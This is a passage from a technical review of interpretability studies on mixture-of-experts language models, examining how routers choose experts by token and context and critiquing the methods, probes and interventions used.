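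Expert outputs are even harder to assign to token or context. An expert in layer 1 might add the same information for "apple" in every text, such as that it is a fruit, which would be an effect of the token. Another might respond to "apple" only in a text about computers, which would be an effect of context. The decomposition puts both under "earlier experts". These outputs usually have the strongest influence from layer 4 onwards in OLMoE, so the decomposition can't assign most of a deep layer's score to either token or context. The embedding's fading influence therefore doesn't show that the token stops mattering. In a different model, Hayashi and colleagues found that the same token kept far more of its experts than chance would predict at every depth they listed.

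The expert outputs can be divided by source token. *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) does this for models without experts. It replaces each nonlinear function in a feed-forward network with its tangent line at the current input, which makes the network's output a sum over the input tokens plus a remainder that belongs to none of them. The sum is exact for the given text. But the tangent slopes and the attention weights each depend on the token and the context together, so the method holds the joint effect of token and context fixed instead of dividing it between them. Applying the method to a mixture-of-experts model would also mean holding the selected experts and their weights fixed.

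### Combining the decomposition with a context swap

A context swap offers a simpler way to divide the expert outputs. The researcher puts the same token in many contexts, calculates every component score in each, and splits the scores by how they behave. For contributor *i*, token *t* and context *c*,

token part = average of sᵢ(t, c) over the contexts

context part = sᵢ(t, c) − token part

No published study appears to have done this with router scores, so it is a proposal and not an established method.

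The table compares two contexts. The first is the two-expert example, and the second uses invented figures with the same divisor. Each entry is a contributor's score for expert 2 minus its score for expert 1, so a positive number favours expert 2.

| Contributor | Context 1 | Context 2 | Token part | Context part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Attention | +1.7 | +0.3 | +1.0 | ±0.7 |
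| Earlier experts | +0.1 | −0.5 | −0.2 | ±0.3 |
| Total | +0.8 | −1.2 | −0.2 | ±1.0 |

Averaged over contexts, the token favours expert 1 by only 0.2, because attention favours expert 2 by 1.0 on average and largely offsets the embedding. A change of context can therefore reverse the choice. If we instead treated the embedding as the token's contribution and attention as the context's, the token would favour expert 1 by 1.0 in the first context and the context would favour expert 2 by 1.7. Averaging also splits the expert outputs into token and context parts, so nothing remains unassigned.

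Some of the token part may not be specific to the token. If a contributor raises the same expert's score for every token, as could happen with the standing committees described earlier, its average would be large for all of them. Repeating the calculation for many tokens and subtracting their overall average leaves the part specific to each token.

The context part includes the interaction between token and context. If every token appears in every context, the researcher can separate that interaction in the same way as for whole router scores.

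The result depends on which contexts the researcher chooses and how many. If the context parts vary randomly from one text to the next, averaging over *n* contexts leaves 1/*n* of their variance in the token part, which is half with two contexts and 5% with twenty. Matching position and length matters as much here as in any other swap.

The method also cannot show where the context first had its effect. Suppose a context causes a different expert to run in layer 3, and this changes the scores in layer 10. The method assigns that change to the context part of the earlier experts' contribution, even though attention must have brought in the context first. The change still counts as an effect of context, which is enough to tell intrinsic from contextual specialisation.

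Song and Zhong split hidden states in a similar way, into an overall mean, an average effect of position, an average effect of the text and a remainder, and likened this to two-way analysis of variance. In GPT-2, BERT, BLOOM and Llama 2, the average effects of texts formed clusters that matched documents or topics. Their factors were position and text, so they did not isolate the effect of the token type, and none of their models had a router. But the same averaging should carry over to router scores. Because the router is linear, averaging its scores over contexts gives the same result as scoring the average of the rescaled hidden states.

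### A learned gate in GPT-2 Medium

In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) split the input of a learned gate into a token part and a context part. GPT-2 Medium has no experts, so Balogh gave each layer a gate that switched between the layer's feed-forward network and a linear substitute that needs less compute. The token part was the embedding, including GPT-2's position vector. The context part was the rest of the hidden state.

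Balogh used 50,000 tokens to train three gates, one on the full hidden state, one on the token part and one on the context part. The table gives each gate's area under the ROC curve for identifying cases where the substitute would be adequate. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Layer | Full hidden state | Token part only | Context part only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.536 | 0.533 | 0.538 |
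| 12 | 0.579 | 0.568 | 0.575 |
| 23 | 0.609 | 0.567 | 0.605 |

Balogh concludes that the decision is contextual and that token identity adds essentially nothing. The context part was nearly as good as the full hidden state in every layer. But all three gates were weak, and in layer 12 the token part alone achieved 86% of the full gate's advantage over guessing.

The definition of the context part is a bigger problem, because that part includes what attention read from the token's own position and everything earlier feed-forward networks derived from the token. Balogh's measurements suggest that it contains information about the token. The embedding and context parts had a cosine similarity of about −0.35, so they pointed in partly opposite directions. Balogh takes this to mean that context overwrites the token's identity, but if the context part contains a partial negative copy of the embedding,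 a gate could get information about the token from it.

In a second test, Balogh listed 221 token types for which the substitute did noticeably worse in layer 12, then looked for them in other Wikipedia articles. Of the 149 that occurred there, only 47 still met the criterion, and the correlation between the token types' averages in the two sets of texts was 0.04. This fits a contextual decision better than an intrinsic one. However, each average could rest on as few as ten occurrences, and a few large values dominated the measurements, so chance alone would have removed many token types from the list.

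The gate was also trained differently from a router. Balogh trained it after the model was finished, to predict when a simpler calculation would be good enough, whereas a router is trained together with its experts. The results for GPT-2 Medium are therefore weak evidence about whether routing in mixture-of-experts models depends on the token or the context.

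## What the router can read from the hidden state

Component scores show which part of the model contributed to a router score. In *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey instead split the hidden state into a part that can change the router's scores and a part that cannot, and they did this for six models. They conclude that routers in the middle layers respond to what a token does in its context and hardly at all to which token it is. That seems to contradict the finding that a token keeps many of its experts across contexts at every depth.

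### The visible and invisible parts

An expert's score is the dot product of its row with the hidden state, so anything in the hidden state at right angles to every row adds nothing to any score. Suppose a router has two experts with rows (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the hidden state is (5, 1). The scores are 6 and −6. The hidden state is also the sum of two parts:

(5, 1) = (3, 3) + (2, −2)

The first part lies along the rows and produces both scores. The second is at right angles to them and contributes 2 − 2 = 0. Any other multiple of (1, −1) would also contribute 0, so the very different hidden state (13, −7) gets the same scores, 6 and −6.

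For a full-sized router, the singular value decomposition finds the same split. It writes the router matrix as W = UΣVᵀ, where the columns of V are perpendicular directions that together span the router's rows. Then

visible part = VVᵀh

invisible part = h − VVᵀh

and W times the invisible part is always zero. A router has at most as many visible directions as experts. In Qwen3-30B-A3B that is 128 out of 2,048, and in gpt-oss-20b it is 32 out of 2,880. The selected experts still process both parts.

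The guarantee holds exactly for the rescaled hidden state that the router receives. If a researcher splits the hidden state before rescaling, the invisible part still affects the divisor, but this matters only if the router has a bias.

Some visible directions cannot affect the choice of expert either. If the router's rows are (1, 1) and (1, −1), every direction is visible, but the first coordinate adds the same amount to both scores, so only the second determines which expert is chosen. In *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues (2026) remove such shifts by subtracting the average row from every row before the decomposition. This leaves 63 directions for OLMoE's 64 experts. In all four models they tested, the remaining directions alone reproduced the router's choices exactly.

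### Probes on six models

Ye and colleagues ran about 2 million tokens of web text through Qwen3-30B-A3B, gpt-oss-20b, GLM-4.5-Air, OLMoE, Granite-4-Tiny and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They trained separate probes on each part. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from a hidden state. The table gives the probes' approximate accuracy at predicting the top-scoring expert.

| Probe trained on | Expert in this layer | Expert in the next layer |
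|---|---|---|
| Visible part | 99% | 35% |
| Invisible part | 67% | 65% |

The 99% is a check that the split works, since the visible part determines the scores. Ye and colleagues interpret the other figures to mean that the visible part "rotates", so what drives routing in one layer becomes irrelevant in the next. In their view, the invisible part accumulates information that experts turn into the next layer's visible part. They also compared each part between neighbouring layers using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The invisible part mostly scored between 0.75 and 0.90, and the visible part scored much lower.

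The split itself would produce much of that difference. If the same hidden state reached two routers that each had 128 randomly chosen visible directions out of 2,048, the two visible parts would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.06, and the two invisible parts about 0.94.

"Irrelevant" is also too strong, because 35% accuracy is far above chance with 32 to 128 experts. Labzin and colleagues fitted a linear rule to each pair of neighbouring layers, and it explained 49% to 79% of the variance in the next layer's visible part. After they aligned the layers' coordinates, a single rule for all layers kept 79% to 90% of that predictive power. The visible part therefore changes with depth in a fairly regular way. It still changes more than the rest of the hidden state, even when the number of directions is equal. In OLMoE, a shared rule explained 50% of the variance for the visible part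 and 79% for an equal number of principal directions, those in which hidden states vary most.

Ye and colleagues then trained probes for language, token identity and position in the text. In all six models, the invisible part carried more information about each of these than the visible part. The gap was narrower in the first and last layers and widest in the middle layers, where Ye and colleagues describe the three features as nearly absent from the visible part. The language result is consistent with *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026), which reports that expert use is most similar across English, Chinese and Arabic texts in the middle layers.

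The comparison is uneven, however, because in Qwen3-30B-A3B the probe on the invisible part uses 1,920 directions, while the probe on the visible part uses 128. A fairer test would use 128 random directions from the invisible part, but Ye and colleagues do not report one. Their token probe also covered only the 100 most common token types, so the result may not hold for rarer words such as "cholesterol".

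### Why a successful probe does not identify a cause

The part of the hidden state that the router cannot read predicts the current layer's top expert about 67% of the time, although it cannot affect that choice. This is because it comes from the same token and context as the part the router reads, so the two tend to vary together.

In the two-expert example, suppose a text produces only the hidden states (5, 1) and (−5, −1). The router sends the first to expert 1 and the second to expert 2. Their invisible parts are (2, −2) and (−2, 2), so a probe trained on those alone would predict the expert perfectly. But replacing the first state's invisible part with the second's would give (3, 3) + (−2, 2) = (1, 5), and the scores would still be 6 and −6.

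The position classifier described earlier has the same weakness. Repeating that analysis on the visible part of the hidden state would exclude directions that don't affect the router.

Finding a feature in the visible part does not prove that it drives routing. The projection VVᵀ weights all visible directions equally, including those that barely affect the scores, and a change in scores changes which experts are selected only if it moves an expert across the top-k cut-off. A direct test would change the feature's component in the hidden state and check whether the selected experts change.

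### Expert paths and the colon

A sequence of expert choices may be specific even if each layer's choice is coarse. Ye and colleagues recorded the top-scoring expert in each of layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b for about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish, then grouped tokens with identical sequences. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words with that meaning. Another contained "cholesterol", "sugar", the Chinese for blood lipids and the Spanish for fat, and a third contained brand names such as Adidas and McDonald's.

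To find out which part of the hidden state produces these groups, they separately sorted the visible part, the invisible part and the whole hidden state into 32 clusters in each layer, matching the number of experts. For each version, they then grouped tokens that fell into the same clusters in all nine layers. They sampled 100 groups of each kind, discarded the roughly 5% that an automated rater could not interpret, and counted the distinct token types among ten tokens from each group.

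| Clustered on | Distinct token types per ten tokens |
|---|---|
| Visible part | 4.3 |
| Whole hidden state | 1.4 |
| Invisible part | 1.1 |

Clusters from the invisible part are almost entirely repeats of one token, while those from the visible part bring together different tokens with related uses. But ten tokens drawn at random from ordinary text would nearly all be different types, so a figure of 4.3 means that tokens of the same type still cluster together far more often than by chance, even when the clustering uses only what can affect the router.

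In the best-known example, Ye and colleagues plotted 500 paths of the token ":" through all 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. They made separate plots for colons in type annotations in code (as in "a: int"), colons that introduce a list or statement, and colons between hours and minutes. Expert numbers are arbitrary, so they reordered the experts in each layer to reduce crossing lines, using the same ordering for all three plots. The paths formed visibly different bundles for the three uses. Since the token is the same throughout, this is clear evidence of contextual specialisation.

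The colon result is weaker evidence that the router responds to the colon's function. The paper reports no measure of how well the paths separate, and the three uses differ in more than function. A colon in a time follows a digit, one in a type annotation follows a variable name inside code, and an introductory colon usually follows an ordinary word. The router could be responding to the previous token or to the kind of text, just as a router can seem to respond to the sense of "bank" when it is responding to the topic. Colons in ratios and Bible references, such as "3:1" and "John 3:16", would be a useful control because they also follow digits but don't separate hours from minutes.

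Ye and colleagues conclude that the path, not the single expert, is the natural unit for interpreting these models. Lasy and colleagues, who found that each expert responds to many unrelated features, also suggest that paths or sets of experts may be easier to interpret. Some of the gain is automatic, because a group defined by nine conditions will be narrower than a group defined by one. Paths also divide text very finely. Ye and colleagues describe thousands of coherent groups but don't report what share of the 10 million tokens falls into them. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) tests the effect of paths causally, by adding a bias to the router scores to force tokens onto a path, such as the one for a colon in a clock time, and measuring how the model's output changes.

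### Similar hidden states get similar scores

Wang and colleagues start from the same linearity but ask a different question. Instead of splitting one hidden state by the router's directions, they compare two hidden states along the main directions of the data. Let Π be the projection that keeps only the *r* directions in which the hidden states from a body of text are largest. Their Proposition 1 is

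‖W(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖ ≤ ‖WΠ‖ · ‖Π(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖ + ‖W(I − Π)(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖

The left side is the distance between the two lists of router scores. On the right, ‖WΠ‖ is the most that the router can stretch a difference along the main directions, and it multiplies the size of that difference. The last term covers the remaining directions and is small if the hidden states lie mostly in the main ones. The proof splits hᵢ − hⱼ into its parts along the two sets of directions and applies the triangle inequality (the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths).

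Wang and colleagues checked this in the middle layer of five models by plotting the distance between hidden states against the distance between scores for all pairs of tokens in 16 passages. The points formed a triangle. Pairs with similar hidden states always had similar scores, while pairs with different hidden states had either similar or different scores. Wang and colleagues describe similar hidden states as both necessary and sufficient to explain similar expert use, but the plot only supports "sufficient". Different hidden states can get identical scores, as (5, 1) and (13, −7) do in the example above.

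Similar scores don't guarantee that the same experts will be selected either. Labzin and colleagues prove that the selected set stays the same if every score changes by less than half the margin between the experts ranked *k* and *k* + 1. Any fall in a selected expert's score and rise in an unselected expert's score then add up to less than the margin, so the two cannot swap places.

### How load balancing hides shared directions

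Proposition 2 concerns a direction that all tokens have in common. Wang and colleagues write each hidden state as h = μ + ξ, where μ is the same for every token and the ξ terms average to zero. They use a simplified load-balancing penalty, the squared distance between the router's average probabilities and equal use of all *E* experts. When scores are small, the softmax is nearly linear:

softmax(s) ≈ 1/E + (s − average of s)/E

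Averaging over tokens cancels the ξ terms and leaves only the effect of μ, so the penalty is approximately ‖Wμ − average of Wμ‖² / E². This is zero when μ adds the same amount to every expert's score. If μ added 3 to expert 1's score and 1 to expert 2's for every token, expert 1 would get too many tokens, and the penalty would push the two additions towards equality, at which point μ would no longer affect which expert the router picks.

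The proof assumes small scores and a router that minimises only this penalty. Real training also reduces prediction error, so Wang and colleagues expect only a partial effect. In gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with a load-balancing penalty, they found that tokens' hidden states became more alike with depth, while the router responded only weakly to the direction they shared. They did not find this weak response in Trinity-Mini-Base or Moonlight, which balance their experts without a penalty. But those two models were also trained with a different optimiser, and in Trinity-Mini-Base the hidden states did not become more alike with depth, so the router had less to suppress.

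In *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026) ran a better-controlled comparison. They trained two models with 1 billion parameters from the same starting weights, one with a load-balancing penalty and one with adjustable biases instead. The first model also had a smaller penalty on the router's scores. The average cosine similarity between router rows in three layers was 0.63, 0.63 and 0.57 with the load-balancing penalty, and 0.32, 0.18 and 0.13 with biases. Their explanation is that the load-balancing penalty adjusts every row along every token's hidden state, including the rows of experts that did not run, so all rows can pick up the same shared component.

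A component that all rows share adds the same amount to every score, as Proposition 2 requires, even though it may look like the opposite of suppression. A router can meet this requirement by having either little weight along μ or equal weight along μ in every row. Ye and colleagues' split would count μ as visible in the second case, which is another reason to subtract the average row first.

### Whether specialisation belongs to the expert

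Wang and colleagues conclude that specialisation comes from how a model organises its hidden states, not from the routing mechanism. An expert is intrinsic for "apple" if the hidden states of "apple", in every context, fall in the region where that expert's score is among the top *k*. That region depends on the router rows of all the experts, because only the *k* highest scores are selected. It does not depend on the experts' own weights, so if someone swapped the weights of two experts and left the router alone, the same hidden states would still go to the same expert numbers in that layer. Calling expert 12 "the fruit expert" because it receives "apple" therefore attributes to the expert a pattern that comes from the hidden states and the router.

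Ahrac and colleagues show that when a token reaches an expert, training adjusts both the expert's row in the router and the expert's input weights along the direction of that token's hidden state. Over time, both come to reflect the same tokens. In OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B, higher router scores correlated with stronger responses inside the selected expert. They also removed the router row's direction from the selected experts' input while keeping the same experts selected. In 15 of OLMoE's 16 layers, this raised the prediction error by at least 1.6 times as much as removing a typical control direction did.

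Their comparison of balancing rules also shows that how the router is trained affects its geometry, so hidden states are only part of the explanation. Routing data can show which hidden states an expert receives, and the expert has probably adapted to them.

### Why identical tokens still share experts in middle layers

Ye and colleagues found that middle-layer routers respond little to token identity, and Li and colleagues found that the embedding's direct influence on router scores fades quickly with depth. Yet Hayashi and colleagues found that occurrences of the same token in different programs shared far more experts than different tokens did, including in middle layers.

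These results are compatible, because a router can treat a token consistently without identifying it. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common token types in ten groups of 100, such as fruits or units of time, and the router sends each group to its own expert. Every token type then keeps its expert in every context, so routing is perfectly intrinsic, but someone who knew only the expert could guess the token correctly just 1% of the time. A probe for token identity would do badly, since it tests whether the router's input distinguishes "apple" from "pear". A context swap would still find complete overlap, since it tests only whether "apple" goes to the same expert in both contexts.

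Some results also depend on whether a study considers only the top expert or the whole selected set. Ye and colleagues used only the top-scoring expert for their paths and expert probes, whereas Hayashi and colleagues compared sets of eight. A few strong dimensions largely determine the top expert. Ye and colleagues predicted it with 31% to 78% accuracy in the layers they list using only the 2% of hidden-state dimensions with the largest average values, compared with at most 6% using random dimensions. Lower-ranked experts depend on finer detail. When Wang and colleagues kept only the 1,200 largest of 2,048 data directions, the top expert usually stayed the same, but the expert in sixth place changed for more than 40% of tokens. A path of top experts can therefore miss token-specific choices further down the ranking. This doesn't explain the weak token probes, because those used the entire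 visible part.

The choice of layers explains some of the apparent conflict with Nuriyev and Kulp, who identified most tokens from their experts in gpt-oss-20b. They used all 24 layers, including the first and last, where Ye and colleagues also find more token identity in the visible part. They did not test the middle layers alone. Combining layers also helps. For a different task, predicting what kind of reasoning step a token belongs to, *Routes of Reasoning* (2026) reports that probes on one layer's router scores did about five points worse than probes on the best layer's hidden state, but that probes on the scores from nine neighbouring layers together matched the hidden-state probes.

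Evidence from single layers of gpt-oss-20b is less clear. Lasy and colleagues listed the 100 token types that most often went to each expert and used the list to predict when the expert would run. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was between 0.28 and 0.32 in all five layers tested, with only a slight dip in the middle. Always predicting that the expert runs would score 0.26, which is barely lower. But a list of 100 token types, from a vocabulary of about 200,000, cannot cover an expert that consistently handles thousands of them, so a low score doesn't rule out intrinsic routing.

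Probe strength also matters. Nuriyev and Kulp's three-layer network recovered much more text than the logistic regression used in earlier work. A stronger probe might also find more information about token identity in the part of the hidden state visible to the router. The shared prompt probably also raised the overlap that Hayashi and colleagues measured.

The grouping explanation is the most convincing of these because it doesn't require either study to be flawed, and a context swap could test it. In the middle layers of one model, a researcher would compare the top-k overlap of "apple" with itself in a new context, with "pear" in that context, and with an unrelated noun. If "pear" shared nearly as many experts with "apple" as "apple" did with itself, the router would be responding to a property the two words have in common. If "apple" shared many more with itself, token identity would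 still affect the choice of experts at that depth.

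## Whether an expert does the same work in every context

The methods described so far measure which experts the router picks for a token, not what those experts compute. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* points out that the same routing choice can lead to different computation, because the router reads only part of the hidden state while the expert processes all of it.

A router can choose the same expert for a token in two contexts even though the expert does different work in each. The earlier two-expert router gives the hidden states (5, 1) and (1, 5) identical scores, so if "apple" has the first state after a recipe and the second after program code, expert 1 runs both times. If expert 1 subtracts the second number from the first and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise, it outputs 4 after the recipe and 0 after the code.

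Routing can also change without affecting the layer's output. If two experts had identical weights, for example, a context that moved "apple" from one to the other would leave the output the same.

Lasy and colleagues give a reason to expect one expert to do several kinds of work. Unrelated features rarely occur together, so an expert can apply a different transformation to each of many features with little interference. But their evidence is about which features predict that an expert will be selected, not what the expert outputs.

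### Scoring neurons by what they contribute

An expert consists of neurons. Each neuron computes one number from the hidden state, called its activation, and adds a fixed vector to the expert's output in proportion to that number. Zhou and colleagues score a neuron by the size of its contributions over a body of text:

score = ‖w‖ · √( Σ [p(t) · a(t)]² ), summed over tokens *t*

Here a(t) is the activation, p(t) is the weight the router gives the neuron's expert (0 if the expert doesn't run), and ‖w‖ is the length of the fixed vector. Suppose ‖w‖ is 2 and the expert runs for two of three tokens, with a weight of 0.5 each time. If the activations for those two tokens are 3 and 1, the score is 2 × √(1.5² + 0.5²), or about 3.16.

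Zhou and colleagues scored the neurons of six models on nine groups of documents, such as medical multiple-choice questions, programming answers and Chinese prose. For each group, they kept the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer (4,096 of 65,536 in OLMoE). Two separate samples from the same group shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, while samples from different groups shared 15% to 24%.

### The shared-token test

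Vocabulary could explain that gap, since code and medical text contain different tokens. Zhou and colleagues therefore recalculated the scores using only the token types that occurred in both samples of all nine groups. The table shows the overlap for four of the six models.

| Model | Same group, all tokens | Different groups, all tokens | Same group, shared tokens | Different groups, shared tokens | Gap kept |
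|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 74.3% | 23.7% | 85.7% | 48.2% | 73.9% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 69.7% | 18.7% | 75.0% | 33.0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 66.1% | 16.3% | 71.7% | 28.8% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 66.4% | 19.3% | 72.8% | 30.1% | 90.6% |

Holding the token types fixed doubled the overlap between different groups in OLMoE, so vocabulary accounts for part of the gap. But most of the gap remained in every model, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that the same token types rely on different neurons in different domains.

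The test covered only 6 to 11 token types, depending on the model, but these made up 9% to 16% of all positions, so each accounted for more than 1% of the text on average. Since they occur in both Chinese prose and code, they are presumably punctuation marks, digits, spaces and line breaks. Such tokens have little meaning of their own, and the model may use them mainly to carry information about the surrounding text. A word like "cholesterol" could therefore behave quite differently.

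Pooling the shared token types also leaves part of the vocabulary problem unsolved. If the shared tokens are mostly line breaks in code and mostly commas in chat, the top neurons will differ even if the expert processes commas the same way in both. Scoring each token type separately would remove this problem.

### How much routing alone could explain

The shared-token test also lets the routing vary. A comma in code may activate different neurons from a comma in a medical text simply because the router sends it to different experts. To estimate how much routing could account for, Zhou and colleagues asked what would happen if every expert ranked its own neurons in the same order for every domain. An expert that supplied 30 neurons to the set for code and 20 to the set for mathematics would then supply the same 20 to both. Adding up these smaller numbers over all experts gives the largest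 overlap that two domains could have:

bound = Σ min(cₑ(domain 1), cₑ(domain 2)) / size of set

where cₑ is the number of neurons that expert *e* supplies. In OLMoE the bound was 39.9% and the actual overlap 23.7%. Across the six models, the actual overlap was between 31% and 63% of the bound. Domains therefore differ in which neurons they use inside an expert, as well as in which experts they use. Some of the shortfall is sampling noise, since even two samples from one domain don't agree completely.

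However, Zhou and colleagues calculated the bound on all tokens, not just the shared ones. Even if an expert treats every "=" alike and every "river" alike, its top neurons will differ between code and novels because the two contain different mixes of tokens. Evidence that an expert treats the same token differently in different contexts would have to come from a test that controls for both token type, which only the shared-token test does, and the experts, which only the bound does. One such test would be to calculate the bound separately for commas.

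Another check divided each score by the square root of the number of tokens the expert had received, so that neurons in heavily used experts no longer had an advantage. The gap between same-group and cross-group overlap shrank from 43–51 percentage points to 27–40. How often the router picks an expert therefore explains part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

They also tested whether the models depend on these neurons. Removing the top 10% of neurons for code cut scores on two programming tests to 0.4% or less in all six models, whereas removing a random 10% never lowered any test score by more than 16 points. But they tested each altered model only on tasks from the domain whose neurons they had removed. Removing neurons that the model needs to write any kind of text would have caused the same drop.

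### Describing experts automatically

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, tried to put each expert's job into words. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on 2 million tokens of varied text, in passages of 32 tokens. At each token, multiply the length of the expert's output by its router weight, which gives the size of its contribution to the hidden state.
2. Keep the 40 passages in which that contribution peaks highest.
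3. Show 20 of them to a language model, along with the three next tokens that the expert most strongly promotes at each peak, and ask for a one-sentence description.
4. Give the description to a language model acting as a judge, with 10 of the remaining passages and 10 passages that strongly activated other experts in the same layer. The judge decides which passages fit.

They applied this to hundreds of experts in OLMoE, ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Most descriptions had an F1 score above 0.8. A judge that accepted every passage would score 0.67, so the descriptions are informative, but their margin over that baseline is smaller than it may look.

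The passages are also extreme cases. An expert in OLMoE runs for about 250,000 of 2 million tokens on average, but its description is based on the 40 passages where it contributes most. It could behave quite differently on the rest. Lasy and colleagues built their descriptions from the features that best predict an expert's selection, and report lower explanation scores of 0.60 for OLMoE and 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b. The scores are not directly comparable, but an expert could well have one prominent function and many minor ones. That would explain how an expert can have a clear description even though Lasy and colleagues found unrelated clusters of features.

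Some of the model-written descriptions were inaccurate. One described an expert in layer 1 of OLMoE as responding to "mid-word and terminal suffixes" in names, brands and technical terms, and had an F1 score of 0.38. The expert actually responded to whatever followed certain openings, such as "up" in "upholstered" and "We" in "Wehrmacht", so the description captured the kind of word but missed the role of the preceding token.

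### Testing the descriptions

To test whether the descriptions predict behaviour, Herbst and colleagues had a language model write 20 new sentences for each of 30 experts in OLMoE. Every sentence has a trigger, where the expert should run, and a target, whose score it should raise. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", "the" is the trigger and "room" is the target. They then ranked all the experts in the layer by how much each directly raised the target's score. In most cases, the expert the sentence was written for came first or at least in the top eight.

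Ranking in the top eight means little here because OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, so any expert that runs and raises the target's score at all will be among them. Ranking first is much better evidence. On sentences written for other experts, the expert did not run in 80% of cases, but an evenly used expert would not run for 87.5% of tokens anyway. The 80% figure is therefore useful mainly as a baseline for how often the expert runs on its own sentences. The ranking also measures direct contributions without removing anything, so it has the weaknesses described earlier for component scores.

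Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts carry out fine-grained operations and are neither domain specialists nor simple token processors. One expert in the last layer of OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX. Another completes phrases from the rules of role-playing games.

For quantitative support, they sorted the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters of related tokens and used Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure how far the tokens each expert promotes differ from the average for its layer. In late layers, the divergence was much larger with 5,000 clusters than with 10, which they take as evidence that experts specialise in narrow tasks rather than broad domains. But merging clusters can never increase this divergence, so finer clusters tend to give higher values for any expert. The broad clusters also don't clearly correspond to subjects. The example they give from the set of 10 consists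 of word stems such as "analys" and "correl".

The individual examples are more convincing than this measure. They suggest that an expert's function is often easier to recognise from what it promotes than from the tokens it receives. But they don't show that the function stays the same across contexts, because the procedure looks for one description that covers all the passages and never compares the expert's outputs for the same token in two different passages.

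### Changing one expert while keeping the text

An intervention can test what an expert contributes. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, the study with the "bank" example, Ternovtsii and Bilak intervened on experts in four ways:

- **Removal.** They set an expert's weights to zero. After "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", removing one expert in layer 6 cut the probability of "brain" from 15.6% to 3.9%.
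- **Steering.** They pushed the router towards an expert associated with words about time. The total probability of such words rose on 43 of 44 prompts, with a median increase of 321%.
- **Suppression.** They blocked the router from choosing an expert. This lowered the probability of time words by 34% for one expert and of place words by 23% for another.
- **Rewriting.** They replaced the vector that the place expert adds to the hidden state. The probability of place words fell by 46% on relevant prompts and did not change on others.

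These are large effects, and several show that a particular expert mattered for a particular prediction. The controls are weaker. Suppressing a random expert had no effect, but a random expert out of 1,024 would almost never have run anyway. Suppressing a different expert that did run would be a better comparison. Steering also shifts the scores of every expert in the layer, so the time expert may not have caused the whole increase.

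Besides being very small and using a cosine router, the model is unusual in a way that matters for the question of stable function. Each expert has a single neuron:

E(h) = w_out · f(w_in · h)

where *f* is a fixed nonlinear function. The hidden state can change the size of the output, and occasionally its sign, but the output always lies along w_out. An expert in this model therefore does the same work in every context by design. An expert in OLMoE has 1,024 neurons and can write in many directions, so the result doesn't carry over. Ternovtsii and Bilak found that steering also works with an ordinary linear router, but they tested that at the same small scale.

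In larger models, removing experts often has little effect. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, removed the most heavily weighted experts at single positions in OLMoE. In the layers they tested between 0 and 9, removing seven of the eight selected experts raised the prediction error by less than 0.083 nats on average, which lowers the correct token's probability to about 92% of its original value. In the last layer, the same removal raised the error by 0.431 nats, which lowers the probability to about 65%. In three models, they also found that statistics such as how often an expert runs did not predict which of a token's experts mattered most.

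### Changing the experts while keeping the text

Counterfactual routing changes which experts run while keeping the text and all the weights fixed. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, applied it to solutions to mathematics problems that the models had already answered correctly. For each token, they sampled 32 alternative sets of the same size from the 32 highest-scoring experts, ran each set in one layer, and recorded the probability of the token that came next. They classed a token as confident if this probability averaged above 90% across the alternatives, ambiguous if it averaged 50% to 90%, and fragile if it was lower. The figures are for the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B.

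| | Confident | Ambiguous | Fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 78.7% | 14.3% | 6.9% |
| Probability with the router's choice | 99.6% | 77.9% | 40.2% |
| Probability with the best of the 33 sets | 99.8% | 88.9% | 60.6% |
| Router's choice was the best | 51.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% |

The choice of which of these experts run hardly matters for nearly four-fifths of tokens, but it matters a lot for fragile tokens. Yoon and colleagues conclude that the router chooses badly for the fragile ones. They found similar patterns in gpt-oss-20b, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and OLMoE.

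That conclusion is somewhat too harsh, because the best of 33 sets, picked with knowledge of the right answer, will beat almost any single choice. On fragile tokens, the router's choice ranked among the top ten 36.7% of the time, against 30% by chance, so it was roughly an average choice. Yoon and colleagues also retrained only the last router, less than 0.001% of the model, and this slightly improved results on competition mathematics in two models. It therefore seems that a router can learn to make at least some of the better choices.

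In *Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) directly compared the outputs of different expert sets in models made by combining the weights of several specialised models. Where the combined model's router chose different experts from a specialist's router, they ran both sets of experts on the same hidden state. The two outputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 to 0.98, although even the most similar pair of exchanged experts averaged only 0.04 to 0.10.

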